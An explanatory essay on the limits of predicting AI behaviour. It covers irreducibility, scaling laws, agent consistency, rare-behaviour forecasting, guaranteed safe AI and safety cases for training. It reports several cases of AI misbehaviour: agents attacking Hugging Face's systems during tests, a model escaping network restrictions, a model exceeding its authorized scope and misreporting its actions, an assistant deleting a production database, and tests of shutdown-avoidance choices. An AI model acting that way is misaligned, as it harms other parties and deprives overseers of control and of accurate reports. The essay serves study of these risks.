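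Wolfram conjectured that in most cases there is no shortcut, according to *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013). He has not proved this. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that he does not seem to decide whether he means that no shortcut exists or that nobody knows one. In the second case, somebody may still discover one.

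The simple definition also has a flaw, which *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes. A slightly different route to step n might have just as many steps as the system's own. It would technically avoid the original steps but save no work, so the process should still count as irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, therefore call a process irreducible if every way of computing step n follows roughly the same path as the process itself. They prove that no computation of such a process can be faster than simulating it. Their theorem does not show that a given neural network fits the definition.

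Irreducibility would matter little for a single answer from a chatbot, because running the model takes seconds. It would matter more for an agent that works for several days. If no shortcut existed, people could learn the result early only by running a copy on a faster computer. Otherwise, they might find out too late, as Wiener feared.

### Predicting a better chess player

Another argument is that people's own ability limits what they can predict. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whom Yampolskiy (2019) quotes in *Unpredictability of AI*, thought writers faced a problem whenever they imagined minds greater than their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used chess to explain the difficulty in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006). As with Huang and AlphaGo, if he could predict exactly where a stronger opponent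 would move, he would be at least as strong, but he can still predict that he will lose.

In *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2014), Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom apply this to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. They argue that if machines could do only exactly what people told them, the programmers would have had to enter a move for every possible position. There are far too many positions for that. Even if the programmers had managed it, Deep Blue would have played no better than they did, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. To build a better player, the programmers had to give up predicting its individual moves, but they were justifiably confident that its moves would tend to lead to a win.

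This is a good argument against the foresight reading, but it shows only that a weaker player cannot predict every move. He can often predict the next move, for instance when the stronger player has an obvious recapture. But if he is right nine times out of ten, and his successes are independent, he has about a 1.5 percent chance of predicting 40 moves in a row.

The argument also needs a qualification about copies. Suppose Kasparov had kept a second Deep Blue, in the same state and working the same way. Before each move, he could have entered the position he was about to create and seen the reply. He would have predicted Deep Blue perfectly without being a better player. He could also have played as well as Deep Blue by copying the second machine's moves. So anyone who can predict Deep Blue's every move can also play as well as it does, but they may be relying on a copy rather than their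 own skill.

Developers are often in this position, because they can run the system in advance. But a copy predicts the system's behaviour only if it receives the same input. In a chess game, Kasparov could enter the position because he could see the whole board. Nobody knows the later inputs of an agent that works on the internet beforehand, because they depend on what other people and computers do in the meantime. A trial run can also cause the harm it was meant to reveal. The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents.

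Yudkowsky specified that predicting the outcome requires knowing and understanding the player's goals. This is easy in chess, because the rules define a win and Deep Blue's programmers wrote the program to win. Even then the prediction can be wrong. AlphaGo, for example, lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol, so anyone who expected it to win them all would have been mistaken.

A trained agent's goal may be uncertain, as METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack suggest. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the developer of a general AI to an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly but assures everyone that it is very safe. They argue that such an assurance is worth something only if developers can verify what the system is trying to do.

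People can sometimes rule out outcomes without knowing a system's goal. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, argues that the laws of physics exclude some futures no matter how intelligent machines become. These limits are very wide, since a great deal of harm is physically possible.

### Does Yampolskiy prove that advanced AI is unpredictable?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turns the chess argument into what he calls a proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts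 the definition. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof.

The weak step is the assumption that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. Kasparov could have predicted Deep Blue's moves by running a copy of it, and a clerk could do the same for a language model with pencil and paper. Given the parameters of a seven-billion-parameter network, the clerk could work out the next token by following the arithmetic, without understanding any of it or being smarter than the network. At one multiplication per second, and roughly one multiplication per parameter, this would take him about 220 years.

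A defender of Yampolskiy could reply that in these cases the prediction comes from the copy or the arithmetic, not from the person's own reasoning. That is fair if the claim is only about what people can work out for themselves in a reasonable time. But developers want to know whether they can find out what a system will do, and they don't mind using a computer. The claim is also modest because a single wrong prediction is enough to make a system unpredictable by Yampolskiy's definition. He accepts that people may still predict outcomes, or predict actions better than chance.

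The other results he cites do not fill the gap. He presents Wolfram's irreducibility as an established limit on predicting complex programs, although the general claim is a conjecture. He quotes Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some computationally irreducible processes become predictable when the observer ignores small details. He also quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who write that theory limits our ability to verify that code will always behave well "unless we execute the code". But executing code does not prove that it will always behave well, since the next input may be different. Katz and colleagues' analysis of the collision-avoidance networks covered infinitely many inputs without running the networks on each one.

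Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, though he thinks people can still make AI safer. This does not follow from his proof, because developers could guarantee that a system is safe without predicting each of its actions. A chess program that chooses only from a correct list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, even if its programmer cannot predict which move it will choose. To give a similar guarantee for a general agent, developers would need an exact definition of the harm they want to exclude and a verifier that could check the whole system. They have neither, so Yampolskiy may be right that nobody can guarantee the safety of such an agent today. But better definitions and tools could change that, and his proof gives no reason to think they are impossible.

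## What can be predicted about trained systems?

A system that is unpredictable in Yampolskiy's sense may still behave as people expect nearly all the time. Researchers are best at predicting overall performance on familiar tasks and the score a language model will reach in training. They are worse at predicting particular abilities, and they are still often wrong about whether a model will succeed at a single task.

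### Twenty failures in a thousand

Suppose a company's AI system fails on 2 percent of its tasks. Over the next 1,000 tasks, the company should expect 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 failures. If the failures are independent, the total will be between 11 and 29 about 97 percent of the time. This prediction of the total is good enough for deciding how many people the company needs to correct mistakes.

But nobody can name the 20 tasks in advance. The best guess for each task is that the system will succeed. That guess is right 98 percent of the time, but it never identifies a failure because it is the same for every task.

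The company also has to estimate the failure rate. If the system failed 10 of 500 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 1 and 3.6 percent, or 10 to 36 expected failures per thousand tasks. The estimate also depends on which tasks the testers chose, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes.

Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate becomes wrong if the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the system fails on 1 percent of routine tasks and 11 percent of unusual ones, and one task in ten is unusual. The overall failure rate is then 2 percent. If customers start sending as many unusual tasks as routine ones, it rises to 6 percent, although the system hasn't changed. The company has no failure rate for kinds of tasks that nobody has tested.

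The prediction also does not hold when failures are correlated. Suppose tasks fail only when an outside database is down, which happens one day in fifty, and every task fails on those days. The average failure rate is still 2 percent, but a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day will see 1,000 failures on those days and none on the others, rather than 20 each day.

Different models can also fail on the same tasks. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become larger and more capable. Suppose a company uses one model to check another, and each fails on 2 percent of tasks. If their failures are independent, both will fail on about 4 tasks in 10,000. If they fail on the same tasks, both will fail on 200, and the second model will catch none of the first model's errors.

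A failure rate also doesn't show how much harm the failures do. Most failures of AI agents are harmless, but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They leave harm out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent.

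### Scaling laws

A company can measure the failure rate of a system it already has, but developers also want to know how good a larger model will be before they pay to train it. They estimate this with scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's loss to its size and the amount of text it trains on. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln p, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

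Researchers have found and rediscovered such regularities since the 1990s, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues named them scaling laws and worked out what they implied for language models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues recommended the formula that developers still use most widely:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant e is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited text. The constants a and b set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers train several small models and choose the five constants that best fit the results.

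Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.3 and an engineer trains every model on the same text. The third term is then constant, and we can say that it and e add up to 2. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, a model with ten times as many parameters has half as much extra loss due to size:

| Parameters | Extra loss due to size | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2 | 4 |
| 100 million | 1 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 2.5 |
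| 10 billion | 0.25 | 2.25 |

An engineer who has trained only the three smaller models has seen the loss fall by 1 and then by 0.5. She can forecast that it will fall by another 0.25, to 2.25, for the largest model. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token would then rise from about 8 percent to about 10.5 percent.

Small measurement errors can spoil such a forecast. If the engineer had measured 2.55 for the third model instead of 2.5, she would have predicted about 2.35 for the fourth by the same reasoning, so her error would have doubled. Real forecasts use more than three models, but researchers have found that the results still depend on the formula, the training set-up and the fitting method.

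Scaling laws for loss give some of the most dependable forecasts about models that nobody has trained yet. Even Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, accept that the loss improves reliably with more parameters, text and computing power. They question how well the loss predicts a model's abilities.

### From loss to abilities

People usually care less about a model's loss than about whether it can answer questions about a document or write working code. Some researchers have found that accuracy on such tasks follows a simple curve as a function of loss, so they can use small models to forecast a large model's accuracy.

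Lourie and colleagues checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study that supported such forecasts. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the other 28, accuracy went up and down, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, was too noisy for a useful forecast, or fell as the loss improved.

The forecasts also depended on choices that might seem unimportant. To compare two models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure the loss of both on a third. For one question-answering task, the choice of that third collection determined which of two collections of web pages, RedPajama or C4, looked like better training text. On a test of common-sense questions, accuracy rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used slightly different models and a different number of answer options.

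The 39 percent figure comes from one set of tasks and models, so it is not a general success rate. Lourie and colleagues also used only existing data, and they acknowledge that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. But in 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still described reliable forecasts of task performance as a challenge and tried to make them without assuming a fixed formula.

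### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Sudden jumps in ability are especially hard to predict. In 2022 Wei and colleagues pointed to tasks on which models below a certain size did no better than chance and showed no sign of improving, while larger models succeeded. They called such abilities emergent. An engineer who has tested only the smaller models has no trend from which to predict the larger models' success.

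Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score can produce the jump. To see how, suppose a model has to write the answer to a sum as ten digits, and each digit has the same, independent chance of being right. The whole answer is right only if all ten digits are, so the chance of that is the chance for one digit multiplied by itself ten times:

| Digits right | Whole answers right |
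|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Suppose each larger model gets ten percentage points more of the digits right than the one before. An engineer who counts correct digits will see steady progress, but one who counts correct whole answers from the same models will see almost no progress for the first three and then a steep rise, with nearly two-thirds of it in the last step.

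This explains some jumps well, and engineers can apply it by looking for a score that improves gradually. But the jump still matters to someone who uses the model to add up invoices, because she needs the whole answer to be right, and that ability does appear late and quickly. An engineer can forecast it from the accuracy on single digits only if she knows how that relates to the accuracy on whole answers. Simply multiplying the digit accuracies gives the wrong forecast if errors tend to fall in the same answers.

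Changing how an ability is scored does not remove every jump, and Lourie and colleagues report that some abilities remain "stubbornly emergent". Chance during training may explain part of this, since the proportion of successful runs rose gradually with model size in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments. With enough runs, an engineer could forecast that proportion for the next size, but she still could not tell whether the one large model she can afford to train would succeed.

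### Predicting success on a single question

Users of a model want to know which questions it will get right, but its average score is not enough to predict this. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 percent on a well-known mathematics test. Used as a prediction, that figure gives the easiest problem on the test the same chance of success as the hardest. People's sense of difficulty is also an unreliable guide, because a language model may solve a college-level problem and then get basic arithmetic wrong.

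Zhou and colleagues described 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding what other people believe. A language model used the descriptions to rate each question on each demand, from 0 to 5 or above. For example, a question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding what other people believe and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

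The same scales can describe a model's abilities. As a simplified example, suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability is only 2. For their actual predictions, the researchers used a standard statistical method that learned from each model's past results which combinations of demands led to failure.

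They tested 15 language models on 16,108 questions. To score the predictions, they paired each question a model got right with each one it got wrong. The score is the proportion of pairs in which the method gave the higher chance of success to the question the model got right. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| What the method had to predict | Score |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
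| Tasks it had not seen | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks it had not seen | 0.75 |
| Any questions, from the model's average accuracy alone | 0.50 |

The method is much better than an average, but on unfamiliar benchmarks it still puts about one pair in four in the wrong order, and its accuracy drops most for models trained to reason at length before answering. A language model trained to predict success from the text of each question did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the ratings capture something more general than the wording.

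The newest models in the study, such as OpenAI's o1, are old by the standards of 2026. The study also mostly used questions that a model answers in a single response, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps, and the result can depend on what happens along the way.

### Does an agent do the same thing twice?

The simplest way to predict what an agent will do with a task is to look at what it did last time. Rabanser and colleagues tested how well this works with 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each agent five times on 165 tasks that required web browsing and other tools, and on 26 customer-service tasks such as changing a flight booking. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero so that random token choice could not explain any differences.

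Suppose two agents both succeed 80 percent of the time. The first always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. The second succeeds on every task in four runs out of five. A customer who has tried a task once knows what the first agent will do next time, but the second may still fail at a task it has just completed. To measure the difference, Rabanser and colleagues used the formula

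consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks,

where p is the proportion of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. The first agent scores 1, because p is always 1 or 0. The second scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

None of the 15 models was very consistent by this measure, and the most recent ones did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Across repeated runs, agents tended to take the same kinds of action but in a different order. Many were also sensitive to wording, so a customer who asked to "end my plan" might get a different result from one who asked to cancel a subscription.

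An agent's own estimate of its success could also help users, but the results were mixed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks for which it reports 80 percent confidence. The newer models were noticeably better calibrated than the older ones. But an agent that reports 80 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its reports don't help users identify which tasks it failed.

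To find them, users need the agent to report more confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Recent models had generally improved at this on the customer-service tasks, but not on the web-browsing tasks, where some of the newest did worse than their predecessors. Good calibration is a form of aggregate prediction, so it can improve even when predictions of single cases do not.

A faulty test can also make an agent look less predictable than it is. The customer-service test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer counts as overconfident. Calibration improved markedly when Rabanser and colleagues left out the faulty tasks. They used only two sets of tasks and connected the models to tools in only one way for each, so agents in other settings might be more or less consistent.

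### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Repeated runs can also show whether a model's mistakes are consistent. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 12 every time, and another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both are always wrong by 2, but someone who has seen the first model's mistake can predict its next answer exactly, and can only guess whether the second model will answer 8 or 12.

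Statisticians separate these two kinds of error with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance between its answers and their own average. The first model has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its error is 2² + 0 = 4. The second model's answers average 10, the right answer, so it has no bias. Its variance is 4, so its error is 0² + 4 = 4.

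Hägele and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used versions of this formula to study how more capable models will fail. If a model's errors are mostly bias, it may be consistently pursuing the wrong goal. If they are mostly variance, the model is what the researchers call a "hot mess". They measured the proportion of error that comes from variance, which they called incoherence and later renamed error-incoherence. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming problems and questions about how an AI should behave. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 answers to each question.

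The proportion of error due to variance rose as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Long reasoning often means a hard question, so the researchers also split answers to the same question into halves by length of reasoning. Variance made up a larger proportion of the error in the half with longer reasoning, although both halves were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In an artificial task, small networks learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias shrank faster than their variance.

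Inconsistent errors are easier to reduce because they partly cancel out when answers are averaged. In an experiment with o4-mini, averaging several answers to the same science question divided the variance by the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Averaging 16 answers would cut a variance of 4 to 0.25. But this works only when the model can try again from the same starting point, and an agent cannot do that once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

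Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that their measure does not support this. It is the proportion of error due to variance, which can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 90 to 1 and variance from 10 to 4, total error falls from 100 to 5, but the proportion rises from 10 to 80 percent. RobertM also argued that the results for model size were mixed at best, and that such experiments provide little evidence about a superintelligent system.

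In the discussion under RobertM's post, members of the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. They maintained that the result about the length of reasoning was extremely robust. Another participant pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so a perfect player could look incoherent by this measure.

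*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions even the result about length. For many questions, a short argument may justify fewer answers than a long one. The pattern would then come from the questions, not the models. This is a reasonable objection to conclusions about what causes the inconsistency, but it matters less for prediction. If long reasoning and scattered errors occur together, a developer can treat long reasoning as a warning sign whatever the cause.

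The critics are right that the experiments do not show what goals a future system will have. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, which excluded one important source of bias, the difference between the training score and what people want. Where that difference exists, they expect it to dominate as models become more capable. The boat that circled for points instead of finishing the race failed in this way, and someone who had watched it for a minute could have predicted that it would keep circling.

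### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some behaviour is so rare that testing may miss it. A developer might try a few thousand queries before release, while users send billions a day afterwards. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly produce none. Over a million queries, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get more information from a small test by measuring or estimating the probability that each query will produce the behaviour, rather than checking whether it does so once. These probabilities are usually tiny, but a few queries have much higher ones and often account for most of the risk. The researchers found that the highest probability tends to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

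Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the worst query in a typical hundred produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁸, and the worst in a thousand with probability 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the probability will be 10⁻² for the worst query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹, or one in ten, for the worst in 100,000. The developer can therefore forecast a serious problem from a test in which the behaviour probably never occurred.

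The researchers used this method to forecast how likely models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet were to give out dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. With a margin that wide, the true value behind a forecast of one in a thousand could be anything from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, but the forecast is still useful to a developer who would otherwise have seen no sign of trouble. Across all the test sizes they tried for this kind of forecast, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

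They also forecast how likely Claude would be to choose an answer that would give it more power or keep it from being switched off, under whichever of many sets of opening instructions made that choice most likely. The researchers had Claude generate 100,000 sets of instructions to stand in for those that developers write. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. These were artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it is carrying out a task.

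Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, which is much smaller than the increase from a few thousand to billions. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of query as the testers, but people who want to misuse a model will change their queries when the first ones fail.

The method also requires someone to define the behaviour beforehand. To forecast the attack on Hugging Face with it, OpenAI would have had to think of agents breaking into another company's systems to learn about a scorer, and then estimate how likely each agent was to do it. Even then, the method calculates the total risk as if each reply were independent, whereas the agents in the attack had been exchanging messages.

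## How far should designers aim for predictability?

Designers can sometimes get the assurance they need by limiting what a system can do, without predicting what it will do within those limits. For example, OpenAI could have prevented its agents' attack on Hugging Face without foreseeing it, by giving them no way to reach the internet. How much more predictable designers should make a system depends mainly on how much harm a failure would do and who would benefit from guessing the system's next move.

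### Why people want predictable systems

In their essay on the ethics of artificial intelligence, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue for predictability by comparing machines with courts. Judges generally follow precedent, even though tying the future to the past may seem absurd to an engineer, because people can write contracts with confidence only if they know how a court will enforce them. On this view, a legal system that gives citizens a stable setting in which to improve their own lives doesn't have to make the best possible decision every time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want programs that take over social functions to be predictable in the same way to the people they govern.

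People affected by a program's decisions often need to predict their own case, while the program's owner may need only the aggregate. Suppose a bank's lending program approves 70 percent of applications year after year. The bank can plan its budget from that rate, but a couple who have to sign for a house on Friday need to know whether the program will approve their application. They could find out from a published rule, such as a loan limit of four times their income. They could also find out from a trained network, if the bank let them enter their details in advance and promised not to change the network before they signed.

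Testers also depend on stability, because a test is evidence about a system's later behaviour only if the system still works as it did during the test. If engineers test a brake controller in 1,000 stops and retrain it the same night, their results describe the controller as it was before retraining.

The demand for predictability is strictest where one error can kill hundreds of people. Regulators expect a failure that would crash a large passenger aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly that long, so engineers can't test for this directly and rely heavily on analysing the design. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They can do this only partly for a trained network, because nobody wrote its parameters.

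The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, gives guidance for systems that assist a crew or work alongside it. Developers have to state the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and provide evidence that it performs well on data outside its training set. The agency calls this process learning assurance. The guidance covers only systems whose parameters stay fixed after approval, so it excludes a network that would keep learning in flight. Developers have to support a prediction about performance under the stated conditions, but they don't have to predict each output.

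### Useless, harmful and exploitable predictability

A designer who can foresee all of a system's output learns nothing from it. In information theory, an output that someone expected with probability p gives them −log₂ p bits of information. An output with a probability of one in eight gives three bits, and one that was certain gives none. People who want a new proof or a chess program like Deep Blue therefore have to accept some unpredictability. Designers can still aim for predictable lifts and brakes, because people don't use those to learn anything.

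A predictable system can also be deadly. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In 2018 and 2019, false readings set it off on two flights, and 346 people died. An engineer with the specification could have predicted how the software would respond to a false reading. But the pilots of the first flight, who had minutes to respond, had no reason to expect it, because Boeing had left the system out of their manuals.

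Predictability may help an opponent. Suppose one patrol must guard two gates. An intruder gains 3 points by getting through gate A unguarded, 1 point by getting through gate B unguarded, and nothing at a guarded gate. If the patrol always guards A, he chooses B and gains 1. If it guards A on three days in four, chosen at random, and B on the rest, he gains an average of 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 at A or 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 at B. His expected gain therefore falls from 1 to 0.75, whichever gate he tries. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on this kind of calculation to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols.

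The patrol's commander can't know in advance where it will be on a given day, but she loses very little. She can still predict that it will guard gate A on about 75 percent of days, which is enough to plan staffing, and the more specific knowledge would have been more useful to an intruder than to her.

### Three targets for a triage tool

Suppose a hospital wants software to decide which emergency patients need a doctor at once and which can wait. The software's designers could aim to know every output in advance, to guarantee that the outputs stay within certain limits, or to know how often the software fails.

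| Target | What the hospital could promise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outputs | Staff can look up the answer for any patient | Doctors check a complete table |
| Guaranteed bound | Nobody with an oxygen reading below 90 percent has to wait | Engineers check one overriding rule |
| Known failure rate | The tool delays fewer than 1 percent of urgent patients | Results from a large sample of similar patients |

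If staff record five measurements, such as pulse and temperature, and sort each into four bands, the table has 4⁵ = 1,024 rows. A doctor who spent a minute on each row could check them all in about 17 hours. The tool's output would then be predictable in every case, but the tool would miss any danger that the measurements don't reveal, such as one suggested only by a patient's description of the pain.

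A network that reads the patient's description might pick up that detail. By adding a rule, the designers could still guarantee that anyone with a low oxygen reading goes straight to a doctor, while everyone else gets the network's answer. An engineer can check the rule by reading it, even if no one understands the network. But some people with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen is always low, will go ahead of patients who need a doctor more. The guarantee also covers only the reading, so a patient with low oxygen could still be missed if a faulty sensor shows 97 percent.

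The designers could estimate the failure rate by running the tool on past patients whose outcomes they know. Suppose it correctly identifies all 300 patients who needed urgent care. A tool that misses 1 percent of such patients would still have about a 5 percent chance of identifying all 300, so the designers could not claim a miss rate much below 1 percent. To claim a rate of one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 urgent patients without a miss. The hospital would also have to repeat the test if its patients changed, for instance in an epidemic of a new disease.

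The hospital could combine these targets by using the network to judge most cases, setting bounds for the few dangers doctors can define exactly, and measuring the failure rate for everything else. Exact outputs are worth their drawbacks mainly where people have to plan around their own case, like the couple with the mortgage, or where a short rule works nearly as well as a network.

### Could developers guarantee that an AI system is safe?

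The most ambitious version of the second target is guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Where certainty is impossible, the proof may instead set an upper limit on the probability of harm.

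For the triage tool, the world model could give the hourly risk of dying while waiting for each type of patient. The specification might require every patient's total risk from waiting to stay below one in a million. If nobody waits more than five hours, the verifier has to prove that the tool never makes a patient wait if their hourly risk is one in five million or more.

The proof depends on those hourly risks being accurate. If a new disease kills faster than the old ones, the proof remains valid but the patients are not safe. Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that nobody has models or data good enough to support strong guarantees about most real-world dangers. Whoever writes the specification can also leave out some kinds of harm, such as a patient surviving the wait but losing the use of a leg.

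The verifier also has limits, since today's tools have trouble with even small transformers. Supporters reasonably reply that the verifier can check each proposed action instead of the network that proposes it. An untrusted system could suggest plans, and a small program that people understand could reject any plan without a valid proof of safety. The untrusted system could even supply the proofs, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But such a filter also rejects safe plans that nobody can prove safe, and for an agent with broad tasks it might reject almost everything.

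Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks most promising for narrow tasks in settings that engineers understand well, like the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues analysed. The world model for an agent that works on the internet would have to include other companies' computers and the people who use them.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies already build such agents and must decide on weaker evidence whether to release them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release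 over safety concerns*, it also used external tools when that was unsafe.

OpenAI calls the ability to stay within such limits "scope authorization". A person who asks an agent to repair a program needs to know that it won't copy her files to an outside service to get the job done. She doesn't need to know which lines it will change, and if she did, she would hardly need the agent. The agent must therefore stay within limits, but it may surprise her inside them. Nobody can yet prove that a general agent will do this, because the limits depend on what she said and what she would have said if asked. OpenAI had to rely on tests, which at best give failure rates.

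Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was less prone to "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing the task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in each of 100 tasks and has permission to work around it in only 90. An agent that always stops at obstacles will stay within its limits but finish nothing, while one that always works around them will finish all 100 tasks but exceed its authority in ten. Training that rewards only finished tasks will favour the second agent. Users want an agent that finishes the 90 and asks about the other ten, so training also has to reward telling the two kinds of obstacle apart.

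The inaccurate reports may be the more serious fault. A user can often undo an unauthorised change that the agent reports, but she may never look for one that the report leaves out, and the developer may underestimate how often such changes happen.

Aggregate evidence was enough for OpenAI to withhold the model from all users, because it did not need to know which ones the model would mislead. But the evidence from one version did not carry over to the next. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and still had to investigate why the newer model was worse. Rai, Mint and Digital Trends give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse it was.

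### Safety cases for training

A dangerous model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company wants developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue training any frontier model with reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for its results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star".

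*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. The writer of a safety case starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a training run, the overall claim might be that the model will not damage anyone else's computers. The smaller claims might include that the model cannot reach the internet and that staff would stop it in time if it did.

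An incident on 20 September, eight days before OpenAI's statement, shows why "in time" matters. An agent in training, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, got past the company's network restrictions and used a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. A safety case limited to the claim that monitors would detect an escape would have been correct, yet the agent would still have had more than two hours to act. Wiener's argument about fast machines implies that a safety case has to cover the response as well as the alarm.

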